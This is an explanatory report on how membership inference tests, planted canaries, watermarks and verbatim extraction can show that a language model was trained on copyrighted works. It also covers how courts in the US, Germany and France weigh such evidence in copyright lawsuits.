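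A claimant can also treat one long book as the collection and its passages as the items, so that a positive result concerns a single work. Maini and colleagues had roughly this in mind for their writer. Longer texts reduce random variation between tokens, but in the OLMo 2 experiment that variation explained only 9% of the variance for scientific papers. Most of the rest was variation between papers, which adding passages from the same paper does not reduce.

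### More likely than not

A claimant in a US or English civil case must show that the claim is more likely than not, which most people would translate as a probability above 50%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 meets that standard if the prior was above 21%. With a ratio of 12.5 the prior has to exceed 7%, and with 31.4 it has to exceed 3%. A modest test could therefore decide a close case. But two experts who agreed that the ratio was 3.8 could disagree about whether the prior was 15% or 25%, and the verdict would depend on which prior the court accepted.

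Treating the standard as a number also produces results that many lawyers find unacceptable. Suppose a developer is known to have picked 600 of 1,000 photographers at random, trained on their work, and destroyed the list. Every photographer can show a 60% probability of use. If that is enough, all 1,000 win, including the 400 whose work the developer never used. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and many think a claimant needs evidence about their own case as well as a favourable statistic. A membership score is better than a bare statistic because it comes from the claimant's own text, but a positive result for a collection is much closer to the photographers' 60%.

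Claims with several parts raise another problem. If a claimant shows a 70% probability that the developer used the book and, independently, a 70% probability that the claimant owns it, the probability of both is 49%. Courts ordinarily ask whether the claimant has proved each part, so this claimant would win even though the whole claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. This suggests that the standard of proof is not a probability threshold, at least for the claim as a whole.

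German civil courts require more than a balance of probabilities. The judge must be convinced that the fact is true, with a degree of certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt in practice. A 58% probability that a flagged text was used in training would not be enough, and a court would want other evidence of use, such as the long passages of lyrics reproduced in GEMA's case.

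## Tests whose error rate can be known

A copyright owner can avoid the unknown error rate of ordinary membership tests by choosing part of the text at random before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues accept three ways to prove that a model trained on a text: planting random strings in it, watermarking it, and getting the model to output long passages of it word for word.

### Drawing a string at random

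Researchers call a random string planted in a text a canary. Suppose a newspaper hides a nine-digit number in the code of an article's web page, where a crawler collects it but readers never see it. The test has four steps:

1. Before publication, the newspaper lists 1,000 random numbers and draws one of them by lot.
2. It publishes the article with that number and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 numbers. A lower loss means that the model finds the number more probable.
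4. It ranks the numbers from the lowest loss to the highest.

If the model trained on the page, the planted number should come near the top. If it did not, the model will still prefer some numbers to others, perhaps because they look like telephone numbers, but it has no reason to prefer the one that the newspaper drew. The planted number is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first and a 1% chance of coming in the top ten. In general:

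false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

Here N is the number of strings in the draw, and k is the lowest place that the owner will count as a positive result.

The formula holds for any model, no matter how it was trained, because the randomness comes from the newspaper's draw. The newspaper therefore needs neither the developer's data nor a reference model. It might draw a number to which the model happens to assign a high probability, but the 1 in 1,000 figure already includes that risk.

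The test requires that every string had the same chance of being planted and that publishing the planted string does not affect the rest of the training data. Harry Potter's name would fail the second requirement because so many websites discuss him, whereas a number hidden in a web page would meet it because nobody writes about the number. The newspaper should also deposit its list and its cutoff with a third party before the model is released. Otherwise a court could not tell whether the newspaper had added weak alternatives later.

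If the planted number came first in half of the models that trained on it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. That would raise a prior of 10% to 98%, whereas the ratio of 3.8 from the OLMo 2 experiment raised it to only 30%.

### How often the string must appear

A model rarely retains a string that appeared only once in its training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) measured how many times a string must appear for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, to retain it. They searched part of BLOOM's training data for hashes, which look random, and compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same format.

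They estimated that reliable detection at a 5% false-positive rate needs about 90 occurrences. Some 128-character hashes stood out after 12 occurrences, with a loss about ten standard deviations below the average for random strings, while 32-character hashes generally needed more than 100. Repeating a hash many times in one document helped less than spreading the repetitions over many documents.

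A newspaper would therefore plant the same string in a hundred or more articles. As with any test of a collection, a positive result would not show which of the articles the developer used.

The number of copies needed also depends on the size of the training set. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models memorized a passage less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger set, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training. The researchers advise developers who want less memorization to enlarge the training set and put sensitive material first, steps a developer could also take to try to make canaries fail.

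Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 44 times as many as in BLOOM's training set. A string would have to appear about 4,000 times in Llama 3's training data to be as frequent as one that appears 90 times in BLOOM's. Fewer occurrences may be enough, since larger models memorize more. When Wei, Wang and Jia enlarged the model and the training data together, a string planted in 256 documents remained easy to detect, though even their largest models were small.

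### Traps inside a single book

Most authors don't have hundreds of documents. Mapmakers used to draw nonexistent streets so that anyone who copied the map would copy the mistake. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They generated meaningless passages, inserted each one into a single book up to 1,000 times, and worked with a team training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. Existing tests could barely detect unmarked books in this model, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

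The table gives the AUC for the traps, using a version of the reference ratio.

| Length of trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The best result is modest, and it requires adding 100,000 tokens to a book, about the average length of the books in the experiment, which is impractical for a printed novel. A website could hide such a trap from readers, however, and the researchers confirmed that the crawling software behind Common Crawl collects text from an invisible part of a page. Odd passages worked better than predictable ones. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the oddest.

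Zhang and colleagues point out that this experiment did not rank each trap against unused alternatives, so it does not establish a limit on the false-positive rate. An author could add that step by generating 1,000 traps, using one drawn at random, and ranking it against the other 999.

### Publishing one of two versions

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, use a coin toss instead of the long list of strings. The owner makes two versions of each item, publishes the one the coin selects, and keeps the other private. Any membership test can then score both. If the developer never used the published items, each has an even chance of scoring higher than its private version.

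A columnist could do this by hand, writing two closing sentences for each of 20 columns and tossing a coin to choose which to publish. If the model gave the published sentence the higher probability in 15 or more of the 20 pairs, the chance of that happening by luck would be 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 2%. The test needs no cutoff for individual columns, and the two sentences share a subject and an author, which removes most of the differences that cause errors in ordinary tests.

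Huang and colleagues also developed a stopping rule that lets an owner with thousands of items query the model on a random few at a time and stop early without exceeding the chosen false-positive rate. They tried the method on image classifiers and on larger models including Llama 2. A developer could weaken the method by ending training early or adding random noise during training, but in their image experiments this made the models noticeably worse.

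Watermarking automates the rewording. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and a language model rewrites the text using green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a short passage contains 28 green words when about nine would be expected by chance. A count that high would occur by chance about seven times in 100 trillion. A model trained on enough of this text also uses green words more often in its own writing. Researchers have detected this effect when 5% of the training text was watermarked, but no single newspaper supplies 5% of a commercial training set.

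*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) needs far less text because it combines the watermark with hidden versions. The owner has a model reword each text several times, watermarking each version with a different secret key, then publishes one version at random and keeps the others private. The test compares the suspect model's loss on the published version with its average loss on the hidden ones.

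Researchers continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included the published versions of four sets of exam-style questions. Each question appeared once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the data. The test detected all four sets, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, and about 600 questions were usually enough for detection. Ordinary membership tests on single questions did no better than guessing. The test also detected 44 posts from a newsletter, with a p-value of 0.0024, and gave no false alarms on models that had not trained on the marked texts.

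The p-values rest on the assumption that a model not trained on the owner's texts has no general preference for the words that one key favours. The method allows an owner to make this assumption safer by drawing new keys for each text.

Some writers won't want software to reword their work. Writers who compared 40 of their own scientific abstracts with reworded versions preferred four of the new versions, accepted 24, and wanted changes to 12. They would also be publishing wording that a machine chose, which US copyright may not protect.

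### Holding back whole works

An author who refuses to change their text can still choose at random which works to publish and give the unpublished ones to an arbitrator for comparison. Zhao and colleagues got false alarms from a blogger's posts, which shows that the arbitrator has to count whole works, not passages.

Suppose an essayist writes 20 essays, publishes ten chosen at random, and withholds the rest. The arbitrator scores every essay and calculates the gap between the published and withheld averages, then repeats the calculation for all 184,756 ways of choosing ten essays from the 20. If only 1% of these divisions give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%. This works even if the essays differ greatly in subject and length, because the published ones were chosen at random.

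With six essays there are only 20 ways to publish three, so a perfect result could happen by chance one time in 20. Quotations are also a bigger problem here than with a hidden number, because if other websites quote the published essays, the model may favour them without having trained on the essays themselves. The author must also wait to publish the rest, because the comparison works only while they stay private.

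### Random strings that are already in the text

All these methods have to be in place before publication. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial way around this. Many web pages already contain computer-generated strings that are random or nearly so, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Since the format is known, anyone can generate more strings that could equally well have appeared on the page.

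For each of 100 real strings in a collection, the researchers generated 127 substitutes and ranked the real string among them. If the model never trained on the collection, the ranks should spread evenly from 1 to 128. The researchers tested four open models whose training data is public. The p-value was below 0.01 for every collection the developers had used, and between 0.07 and 0.96 for the collections they had not used. Only a handful of the collections were unused, but the test's design limits false alarms, as with canaries. The test fails if the substitutes differ even slightly from the real strings. When they generated strings with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the test falsely reported use.

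The method could help the owner of a programming forum or a software company with a large stock of published code, but not a novelist, because novels contain no hashes. The owner must also check that the strings do not appear elsewhere, since copies of a program include its hashes. The researchers tried to extend the method to school mathematics problems by replacing the real numbers with new ones. This is less reliable because the original numbers may not be random. For example, a teacher who writes a problem about 48 paper clips probably chose 48 because it is easy to halve.

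### SIGIL and the ratio of 73 to 1

Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, reports a likelihood ratio of 73 for canaries, which would raise a prior probability of 10% to 89%, and presents the method as suitable for court. But the ratio comes from a computer simulation, and Weinberg did not train or test any models.

For each simulated model, the program drew 30 random numbers to stand for the model's scores on the canaries. If the model counted as trained, the program raised the average of those numbers by an amount Weinberg had set from earlier research on memorization. The increase was larger for larger models and for owners who marked more of their documents. The ratio of 73 is the detection rate of 73.4% divided by a false-positive rate of 1%, for a simulated model with 7 billion weights and canaries in 10% of the documents.

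The detection rate therefore follows from the size of the increase that Weinberg assumed. It also looks too high for the simulation. The average score in that setting was 2.35, and the cutoff for a 1% false-positive rate was 2.326, so only about half of the trained models should have passed. Weinberg acknowledges that the method still needs testing on real models, and until then an expert should not give a court the figure of 73.

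Some of SIGIL's canaries would also be awkward to use. A newspaper, for example, could not insert an invented technical claim into an article. Invented phrases lack the set of equally likely alternatives that a random number has, so the false-positive rate is correct only if the comparison phrases are exactly as predictable as the canaries, which the simulation assumes.

### What a canary proves, and how a developer can remove it

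A positive result shows that the developer trained on the marked file or on a copy that kept the mark. This can reveal where the text came from, which ordinary tests cannot. If a newspaper puts one string in its free pages and another in its subscriber edition, a positive result for the second string points to the subscriber edition. It does not show that the developer itself got past the paywall, because a pirate site may have copied the page with its hidden code.

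The result does not show whether the model's output copies the article, because a model can assign an unusually high probability to a nine-digit number and still be unable to reproduce a sentence of the article around it.

A negative result proves little, since developers routinely clean their data. Software that extracts an article from a page may drop hidden text, and a filter may remove strings that look like gibberish. Removing repeated passages would destroy traps, but most developers remove only duplicate documents, not repeated passages. Shilov and colleagues suggest changing a few tokens in each copy of a trap so that exact matching misses it. Another kind of mark replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, a change that a program can easily reverse. Huang's *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*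 (2026) describes AcidWash, a program that cleans marked data and weakens detection while keeping the data useful for training.

Most of these tests also need token probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. Once an owner reveals a string in a lawsuit, anyone can look it up and filter it out.

### Long passages in the model's output

Extraction needs no preparation, so it can be used on works that are already published. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that GEMA established memorization by prompting ChatGPT, without relying on any disclosure OpenAI was required to make.

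Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as another kind of ranking. Out of all the texts that could plausibly follow a prompt, the model produced the claimant's. If each of those texts were equally likely for a model that had not trained on the work, then:

false-positive rate ≤ (prompts tried) ÷ (plausible outputs), approximately

The number of plausible outputs grows very quickly with length. The table assumes that each word has only two equally good choices, as in the rough calculation about GEMA's lyrics, and that the claimant tries 1,000 prompts.

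| Words reproduced | Plausible outputs | Chance of a match without training, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 98% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 | about 1,000 trillion | 1 in a trillion |

A match of ten words proves nothing here, but a match of fifty is practically conclusive. A defence of independent creation fails for the same reason. Two people may well write the same short phrase, but neither a person nor a machine will produce the same fifty unusual words without some copy of them.

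The tens of thousands of attempts OpenAI complained about therefore make little difference to whether the *New York Times* examples prove training. With 50,000 attempts, the chance of a fifty-word match in this example is about one in 20 billion. The claimant should still record every prompt, because the calculation depends on the number of attempts.

Several other explanations have to be excluded before a match counts as proof of training:

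- The product may have retrieved the text from the web.
- The text may have been in the prompt or earlier in the conversation. A model asked to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not it trained on it.
- The passage may have only one likely continuation. Any model can continue "1 2 3 4", and many can finish a standard legal notice.
- The claimant's work may itself have taken the passage from elsewhere.

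As with ordinary tests, a passage from the middle of a book is better evidence than the opening, which is often quoted elsewhere. A match with a public-domain work proves that the work was used in training but supports no copyright claim.

Extraction, unlike a canary, provides evidence about a model's output as well as its training. A long passage of protected writing in a chatbot's answer is itself a reproduction, and it supports the argument that the weights hold a copy. Extraction does not identify the file that the developer used, whereas a canary on a licensed lyrics site might have shown whether GEMA's lyrics came from that site.

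The method finds few works because, as Wei, Wang and Jia note, a model cannot reproduce most of the texts it trained on. As the example of *Sandman Slim* showed, an author who cannot extract their book from a model has learned almost nothing about whether the developer used it, and can plant a canary only in their next book.

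## Using the evidence at each stage of a lawsuit

A positive membership test result helps with some parts of a copyright claim but hardly at all with others. The table lists what a US claimant may have to show, and assumes the result is reliable.

| What the claimant must show | What a positive membership result adds | What usually proves it better |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nothing | Registrations and contracts |
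| Access | A great deal, since nobody can train on a text they never had | Download records |
| Actual copying | A great deal, though not which file the developer used or how many copies it made | Training files, or an admission |
| Substantial similarity | Almost nothing, since a score does not measure how much protected expression the developer took | The developer's file, or an output, next to the work |
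| An infringing output | A little, by making it less likely that a resemblance is coincidence | Saved prompts and answers |
| Harm | Nothing about lost sales, but some support where the copying is itself the injury | Sales figures and licence fees |

A membership inference result has to be stronger at trial than in a complaint. A complaint only has to make the claim plausible, while at trial the claimant has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. Between the complaint and trial, the claimant usually gets to see the developer's files, which can make the test unnecessary.

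### A proposal for measuring access and similarity

In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues try to quantify two rows of the table. They consider only whether the finished model is a copy of a work. In their scheme, access means that the developer trained on the work or on something that shares its protected expression, and similarity means that someone can reconstruct that expression from the model.

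One proposal defines access with a game. If the work is a novel, the developer tosses a coin. On heads, it trains a model on all its data, including every version of the novel, and on tails it leaves those versions out. The claimant receives the model, the novel and the rest of the training data, and guesses the result of the toss. The accusation is strong if the claimant's test usually flags models trained on the novel and rarely flags the others. A developer can answer by proving that no test with the same false-positive rate could flag more than a small share of the models trained on the novel.

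The similarity game gives the claimant less information. They know something about the novel, such as its title or subject, but do not have the text, and they try to get the model to produce it. They succeed if the output is within a chosen distance of the original. Saha and colleagues limit what the claimant knows because someone who already has the whole novel could "reconstruct" it without using the model.

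A developer could protect itself in both games with differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any one item and adds random noise. For membership tests, it guarantees that:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, 0.00001 in these experiments. The strictest setting that Saha and colleagues tried was ε = 5, which caps the true-positive rate at about 148 (e⁵) times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the cap is about 15%. At 1%, it is 148%, so it has no effect. The guarantee also has to cover every version of the work in the training data, and under the standard rule ε grows in proportion to the number of versions, so the famous novels that models memorize best would get the least protection.

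In practice, differential privacy protected training data better than it guarantees. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on abstracts of mathematics papers and on creative-writing prompts, and Stable Diffusion on two sets of images. Differential privacy made both membership tests and reconstruction less successful, even at ε = 50, with a modest loss of quality. At the strictest setting, a fluency score for the creative writing fell from 3.86 to 3.58. The researchers also tried a filter that blocks an answer when the model assigns it a far higher probability than either of two models that were each trained on half the data. The filter barely hindered either kind of attack, because it restricts the model's output without changing its weights.

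This is weak evidence that differential privacy would defeat a determined claimant. Saha and colleagues' definition requires the protection to hold against the best possible test, but for text they ran only Min-K%++, which did little better than guessing in the OLMo 2 experiment.

The scheme proposed by Saha and colleagues also matches legal concepts only loosely. A court can find that a developer had access to a work because it downloaded a copy, whether or not it then trained on it. The scheme's text measures compare wording and meaning, and they count similarities in facts and stock phrases that a court would leave out. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures protected expression. Their scheme could help a court decide whether a model's weights contain a copy, but not whether the developer made copies while building the model.

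### What claimants have put in their complaints

A US defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible. Two lawsuits by news sites against OpenAI tested how much a claimant must allege at this stage when it cannot see the training data.

Both relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as a title, an author's name or a copyright notice. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide an infringement. The claim appeals to news sites because most courts do not require them to have registered their articles, and because the statute sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

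The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued in February 2024 and had to amend its complaint because the first version was too vague. The second version offered several kinds of evidence that OpenAI had used its articles, which Rakoff's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out:

- OpenAI had published a list of the 1,000 most common web domains in WebText, a training set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The list counted 6,484 pages from The Intercept.
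- The Intercept's data scientist found 5,026 of its pages in a public imitation of WebText, and 2,753 in a public re-creation of C4, a Google dataset that The Intercept thought resembled one of OpenAI's.
- ChatGPT had reproduced parts of three articles.
- OpenAI had signed licensing deals with other publishers. One of its employees had said that these were "largely not" about training, and The Intercept argued that they must then be partly about training.

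To show that OpenAI had removed the credits, The Intercept named in its complaint two programs that OpenAI had used to extract text from web pages, Dragnet and Newspaper. Dragnet keeps the main text of an article and drops the footer and copyright notice. Newspaper can capture the author and title, but The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had chosen not to use that feature. It attached examples of articles as processed by each program.

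Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, found this plausible. He did not expect more at such an early stage, particularly because OpenAI kept the data for its latest models secret. A plaintiff may plead on "information and belief" when only the defendant has the facts.

The claims against Microsoft failed because they lacked similar detail. The Intercept relied on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the computers it supplied and its chief executive's remark that "we have the data, we have everything". Rakoff looked up the interview and concluded that the remark more plausibly referred to Microsoft's contract rights and its own abilities.

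A membership test would have added little to a list with 6,484 pages on it. Such a test could matter more for a newer model whose developer has published no such list. Lawyers who sign a complaint must have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts, and a test that flags many of a client's articles is a better basis for an accusation than a hunch. The judge would have to accept that the test gave those scores, but not the conclusion that the developer used the articles.

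### Raw Story and The Intercept

Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites with more than 400,000 articles between them, also sued OpenAI in February 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had put thousands of their articles into ChatGPT's training data without the credits, but they did not bring an ordinary infringement claim.

Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, dismissed their case on 7 November 2024. A federal court can hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* explains that she found no harm in having articles sit in a training set without their credits. The sites had not shown that ChatGPT had given anyone such an article, and she thought the chance of that happening was remote because the training set was so large. She added that their real complaint was about unpaid training, which this statute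 does not cover. She assumed that OpenAI had trained on the articles and still dismissed the case, so a perfect membership test would not have changed the result.

Two weeks later Rakoff let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI go ahead. He dismissed the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had distributed articles without credits, because nothing showed that they had shared the training data with each other.

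At the time, Levi and Broitman wondered in *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* whether the three outputs had made the injury concrete enough. The reasons Rakoff published the following February were different. He compared the removal of credits to an interference with property, the kind of harm that copyright owners have sued over since the eighteenth century, and held that such an injury does not depend on publication to anyone else.

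The outputs mattered for another element, OpenAI's knowledge that removing the credits would help or hide an infringement. Rakoff did not see how removing credits from a private dataset would conceal anything. But he accepted that users might share an article that ChatGPT had reproduced without its author's name, and that OpenAI could have foreseen this, partly because it had promised to cover the costs of business users sued for copyright infringement.

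The Intercept got each of the three outputs by giving ChatGPT four paragraphs of an article and the first sentence of the fifth, and asking only for the continuation. ChatGPT supplied roughly the next 20 words. A match of that length is unlikely to be chance, although four paragraphs of context make the next words easier to guess. The outputs are therefore fair evidence that ChatGPT was trained on the articles, but they reveal little about what ordinary readers receive. OpenAI called the prompts contrived, and Rakoff answered that the complaint only had to show that the chatbot could still reproduce articles.

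Other rulings from the same court left the matter unsettled. In the combined newspaper case, the Southern District of New York (2025) held that the publishers had standing. It let the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue removal claims against OpenAI, but found that *The New York Times* had not stated one. According to Sookman (2025), Judge Stein allowed similar claims that December in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, along with claims over ChatGPT's outputs. He also ruled that ignoring a robots.txt file does not violate the statute's separate ban on getting around technical protection.

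On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, revived the Raw Story case (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*), with the judges split two to one. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, Judge Richard Wesley, in the majority, accepted that OpenAI's method of removing the credits, as the sites described it, involved making unauthorized copies of the articles, which is a traditional injury. He left open whether removing credits is an injury on its own. The court told the trial judge to let the sites amend their complaint, according to Raw Story (2026), and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

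Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because the sites would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had copied the articles with their credits attached. His objection that the injury does not match the statute is fair. But a program that extracts an article's text copies it and drops the credits in one operation, so it is artificial to make the claimant separate the two before the case has begun.

The ruling makes evidence of use in training more useful to these claimants. Under McMahon's approach, they needed to point to an output. Now an article's presence in the training data helps to establish the copying that gives them standing, and a membership test could help to show that the article was there. But a test on the body of an article cannot show whether the training data also included the author's name. To show that, the sites need the training files or evidence about the extraction software,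 such as The Intercept offered.

### Looking at the training data

If the complaint survives, each side has to hand over relevant documents, in a process US lawyers call discovery. The claimant can ask the developer to admit in writing that it trained on a list of works, question its engineers under oath and have an expert search the data. The authors in *Bartz* identified their books this way.

Searching training data can be cumbersome, as the news publishers' case against OpenAI shows. In 2024 OpenAI gave the publishers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines on which to search its training data for the publishers' articles. In a letter to the court that November, the lawyers wrote that the team had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names,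 so the publishers could not use it to determine where their articles had been used to build the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested.

Even a slow search can show the publishers things a membership test can't, including where each copy came from and whether its credits survived. The expert should search for many short passages from each article, as the authors' expert proposed in *Bartz*, because a search for the full text can miss a copy that was cleaned or reformatted.

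Membership inference becomes useful again when the training files are no longer available. OpenAI deleted two collections of books, books1 and books2, that it had used to train GPT-3, and authors suing the company have sought its internal messages about the deletion. A membership test on a surviving model might provide some evidence of what those collections contained. Discovery could also improve the test, because the developer's remaining files would supply works that it certainly used and similar works that it certainly did not. With enough of both, an expert could estimate the test's error rates on the model in dispute. The estimate would be an average, and it would be unreliable for books unlike those in the sample.

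In some cases the law offers a stronger remedy for missing files. If a company should have kept records for a lawsuit and destroyed them to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. The claimant then does not need a membership inference test, but does have to prove the company's intent, and the company may have deleted a dataset because it no longer needed it.

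German courts have no equally broad discovery. Under section 101a of the German Copyright Act, a copyright owner can demand to inspect an item or a document if an infringement is sufficiently probable. A membership result might be more useful in supporting such a demand than at trial, because the owner would only be using it to get access to better evidence.

### Whether an expert could present the test

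A claimant who still needs the test at trial must persuade the judge to admit it before a jury can hear about it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met.

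In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors as a guide, rather than a checklist, for judges assessing the reliability of expert testimony. A judge could use them to evaluate, for example, the testimony of an expert who concludes that a chatbot was trained on a certain novel because the novel scored above a cutoff taken from 500 others.

**Testing.** Researchers have tested the methods on models whose training data is public, and have learned a good deal about when they fail. Those tests did not include this chatbot, so the Copilot judge's objection would apply. The expert could answer that objection with error rates measured on works from the developer's files.

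**Peer review and publication.** A membership test does well on this factor, but the published work also includes criticism of such tests. Das and colleagues showed that a program that never queried a model beat the best tests on several datasets, and a developer's lawyer would question the expert about that paper.

The main weakness of the expert's evidence is that an outsider cannot reliably measure the test's false-positive rate for an ordinary published text on a commercial model. The rate can be reliably measured for planted random strings.

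No professional body prescribes which cutoff or comparison texts an expert should use, or how many tests the expert may try. Writing a plan before the first test would help make up for the lack of a standard.

**General acceptance.** Security researchers widely accept membership inference as a way to measure how much a model leaks about its training data. That is different from accepting it as proof that a company trained on a particular novel, which Zhang and colleagues reject. They do accept planted strings and long verbatim extraction as proof.

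A judge would have good grounds to exclude an expert's conclusion about whether a model was trained on a particular novel if it rests on an ordinary membership inference score. Evidence that a planted string ranked first among a thousand alternatives should be much easier to admit, provided the copyright owner can prove how and when the string was randomly chosen. A middle option is for the expert to report only how much more probable the score would be if the developer had used the book than if it had not, with a range for the error rate, and leave the conclusion to the jury.

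Expert testimony must help the jury. If the developer has already admitted training on the novel, as Meta did in *Kadrey*, even an excellent test gives the jury no new information, and the judge can exclude it for that reason.

### Scores without an expert

A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by offering a score without an expert. For example, a paralegal could run a commercial detection program on a client's book and print the result without knowing how the program works. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and released it for comment in August 2025.

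In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend its proposed rule on "machine-generated" evidence for now, and rewrote it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the public comments as mixed, with most commenters finding the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. The new draft applies to the output of artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A party offering such output without an expert would have to meet the conditions in Rule 702. It would also have to give the other side notice and, ordinarily, call an expert to explain how the system works.

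LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned to discuss the draft at a small conference in autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The draft would probably cover the paralegal's printout, since a program that classifies a book as used or unused is making a prediction. It would probably also cover a chatbot's answer to whether it trained on the book, though that answer is very weak evidence because a model has no dependable record of its own training data. But when a chatbot reproduces a chapter, the claimant offers the transcript as the copy itself, not as an opinion about one, so someone only has to testify that the transcript is genuine. The claimant needs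 an expert to use the transcript as evidence of what was in the training set.

Rule 707 would change nothing for a claimant who calls a qualified expert, because Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI.

### Laws that would presume use

Some legislators want to relieve claimants of much of this work. In France, a bill that journalists call the Darcos bill, after Senator Laure Darcos, would make courts presume that an AI provider had used a protected work once a clue (*indice*) made the use plausible (*vraisemblable*). The version in the Assemblée nationale's *Texte de la commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2026) would apply in any civil dispute, including lawsuits already under way. The clue could concern the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it did not use the work.

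The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026 (Adami, *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat*, 2026). Deputies in the National Assembly ran out of time to debate it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). The bill came back in November, and on the 19th Burnod reported in *PPL Darcos* (2026) that the far-right National Rally was trying to slow the debate with a series of amendments, after a similar effort by President Macron's party.

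A membership result could plausibly trigger the presumption in the French bill. The wording seems broad enough to cover a score based on the model's behaviour, and a clue only has to make the use plausible. The bill does not say how strong a clue must be, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether a positive result that raises the probability of use from 10% to 30% is enough. Many claimants would not need a test, since finding the work in a dataset that the provider is known to have used would be a better clue.

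A membership result would be almost useless for rebutting the presumption, because a negative result on one book barely lowers the probability that a developer used it. The provider would need to search its training files and show that the work is not there.

Rightholders say they need the presumption because only the AI companies know what they used. Their joint statement, *Présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels par les IA* (2025), presents it as a way to make existing rights effective and traces it to a recommendation by the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* adds that national talks between rightholders and AI providers had produced no agreement.

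Opponents answer that nobody can prove a negative. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, argues that the bill would demand impossible proof, multiply lawsuits and penalize French AI companies. Digital businesses have also warned that some models could leave France, although Boero notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) that they gave no example.

A company that kept its training data can search it for a novel, as Meta's and Anthropic's opponents did, so "impossible" is too strong in its case. The objection has more force for a start-up that builds a product on someone else's open model. The bill covers providers of systems as well as models, and the start-up may have no training files to search. If a weak test can trigger the presumption, innocent companies would also bear the expense of rebutting it whenever the test gives a false positive.

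Kasbarian (2026), one of two deputies who tried to narrow the bill, proposed in *Amendement n° 69* to exclude providers that rely on the exception for text and data mining. The proposal confuses whether a provider used a work with whether the use was lawful. The bill presumes only the use, so a provider could still argue that the exception made it lawful.

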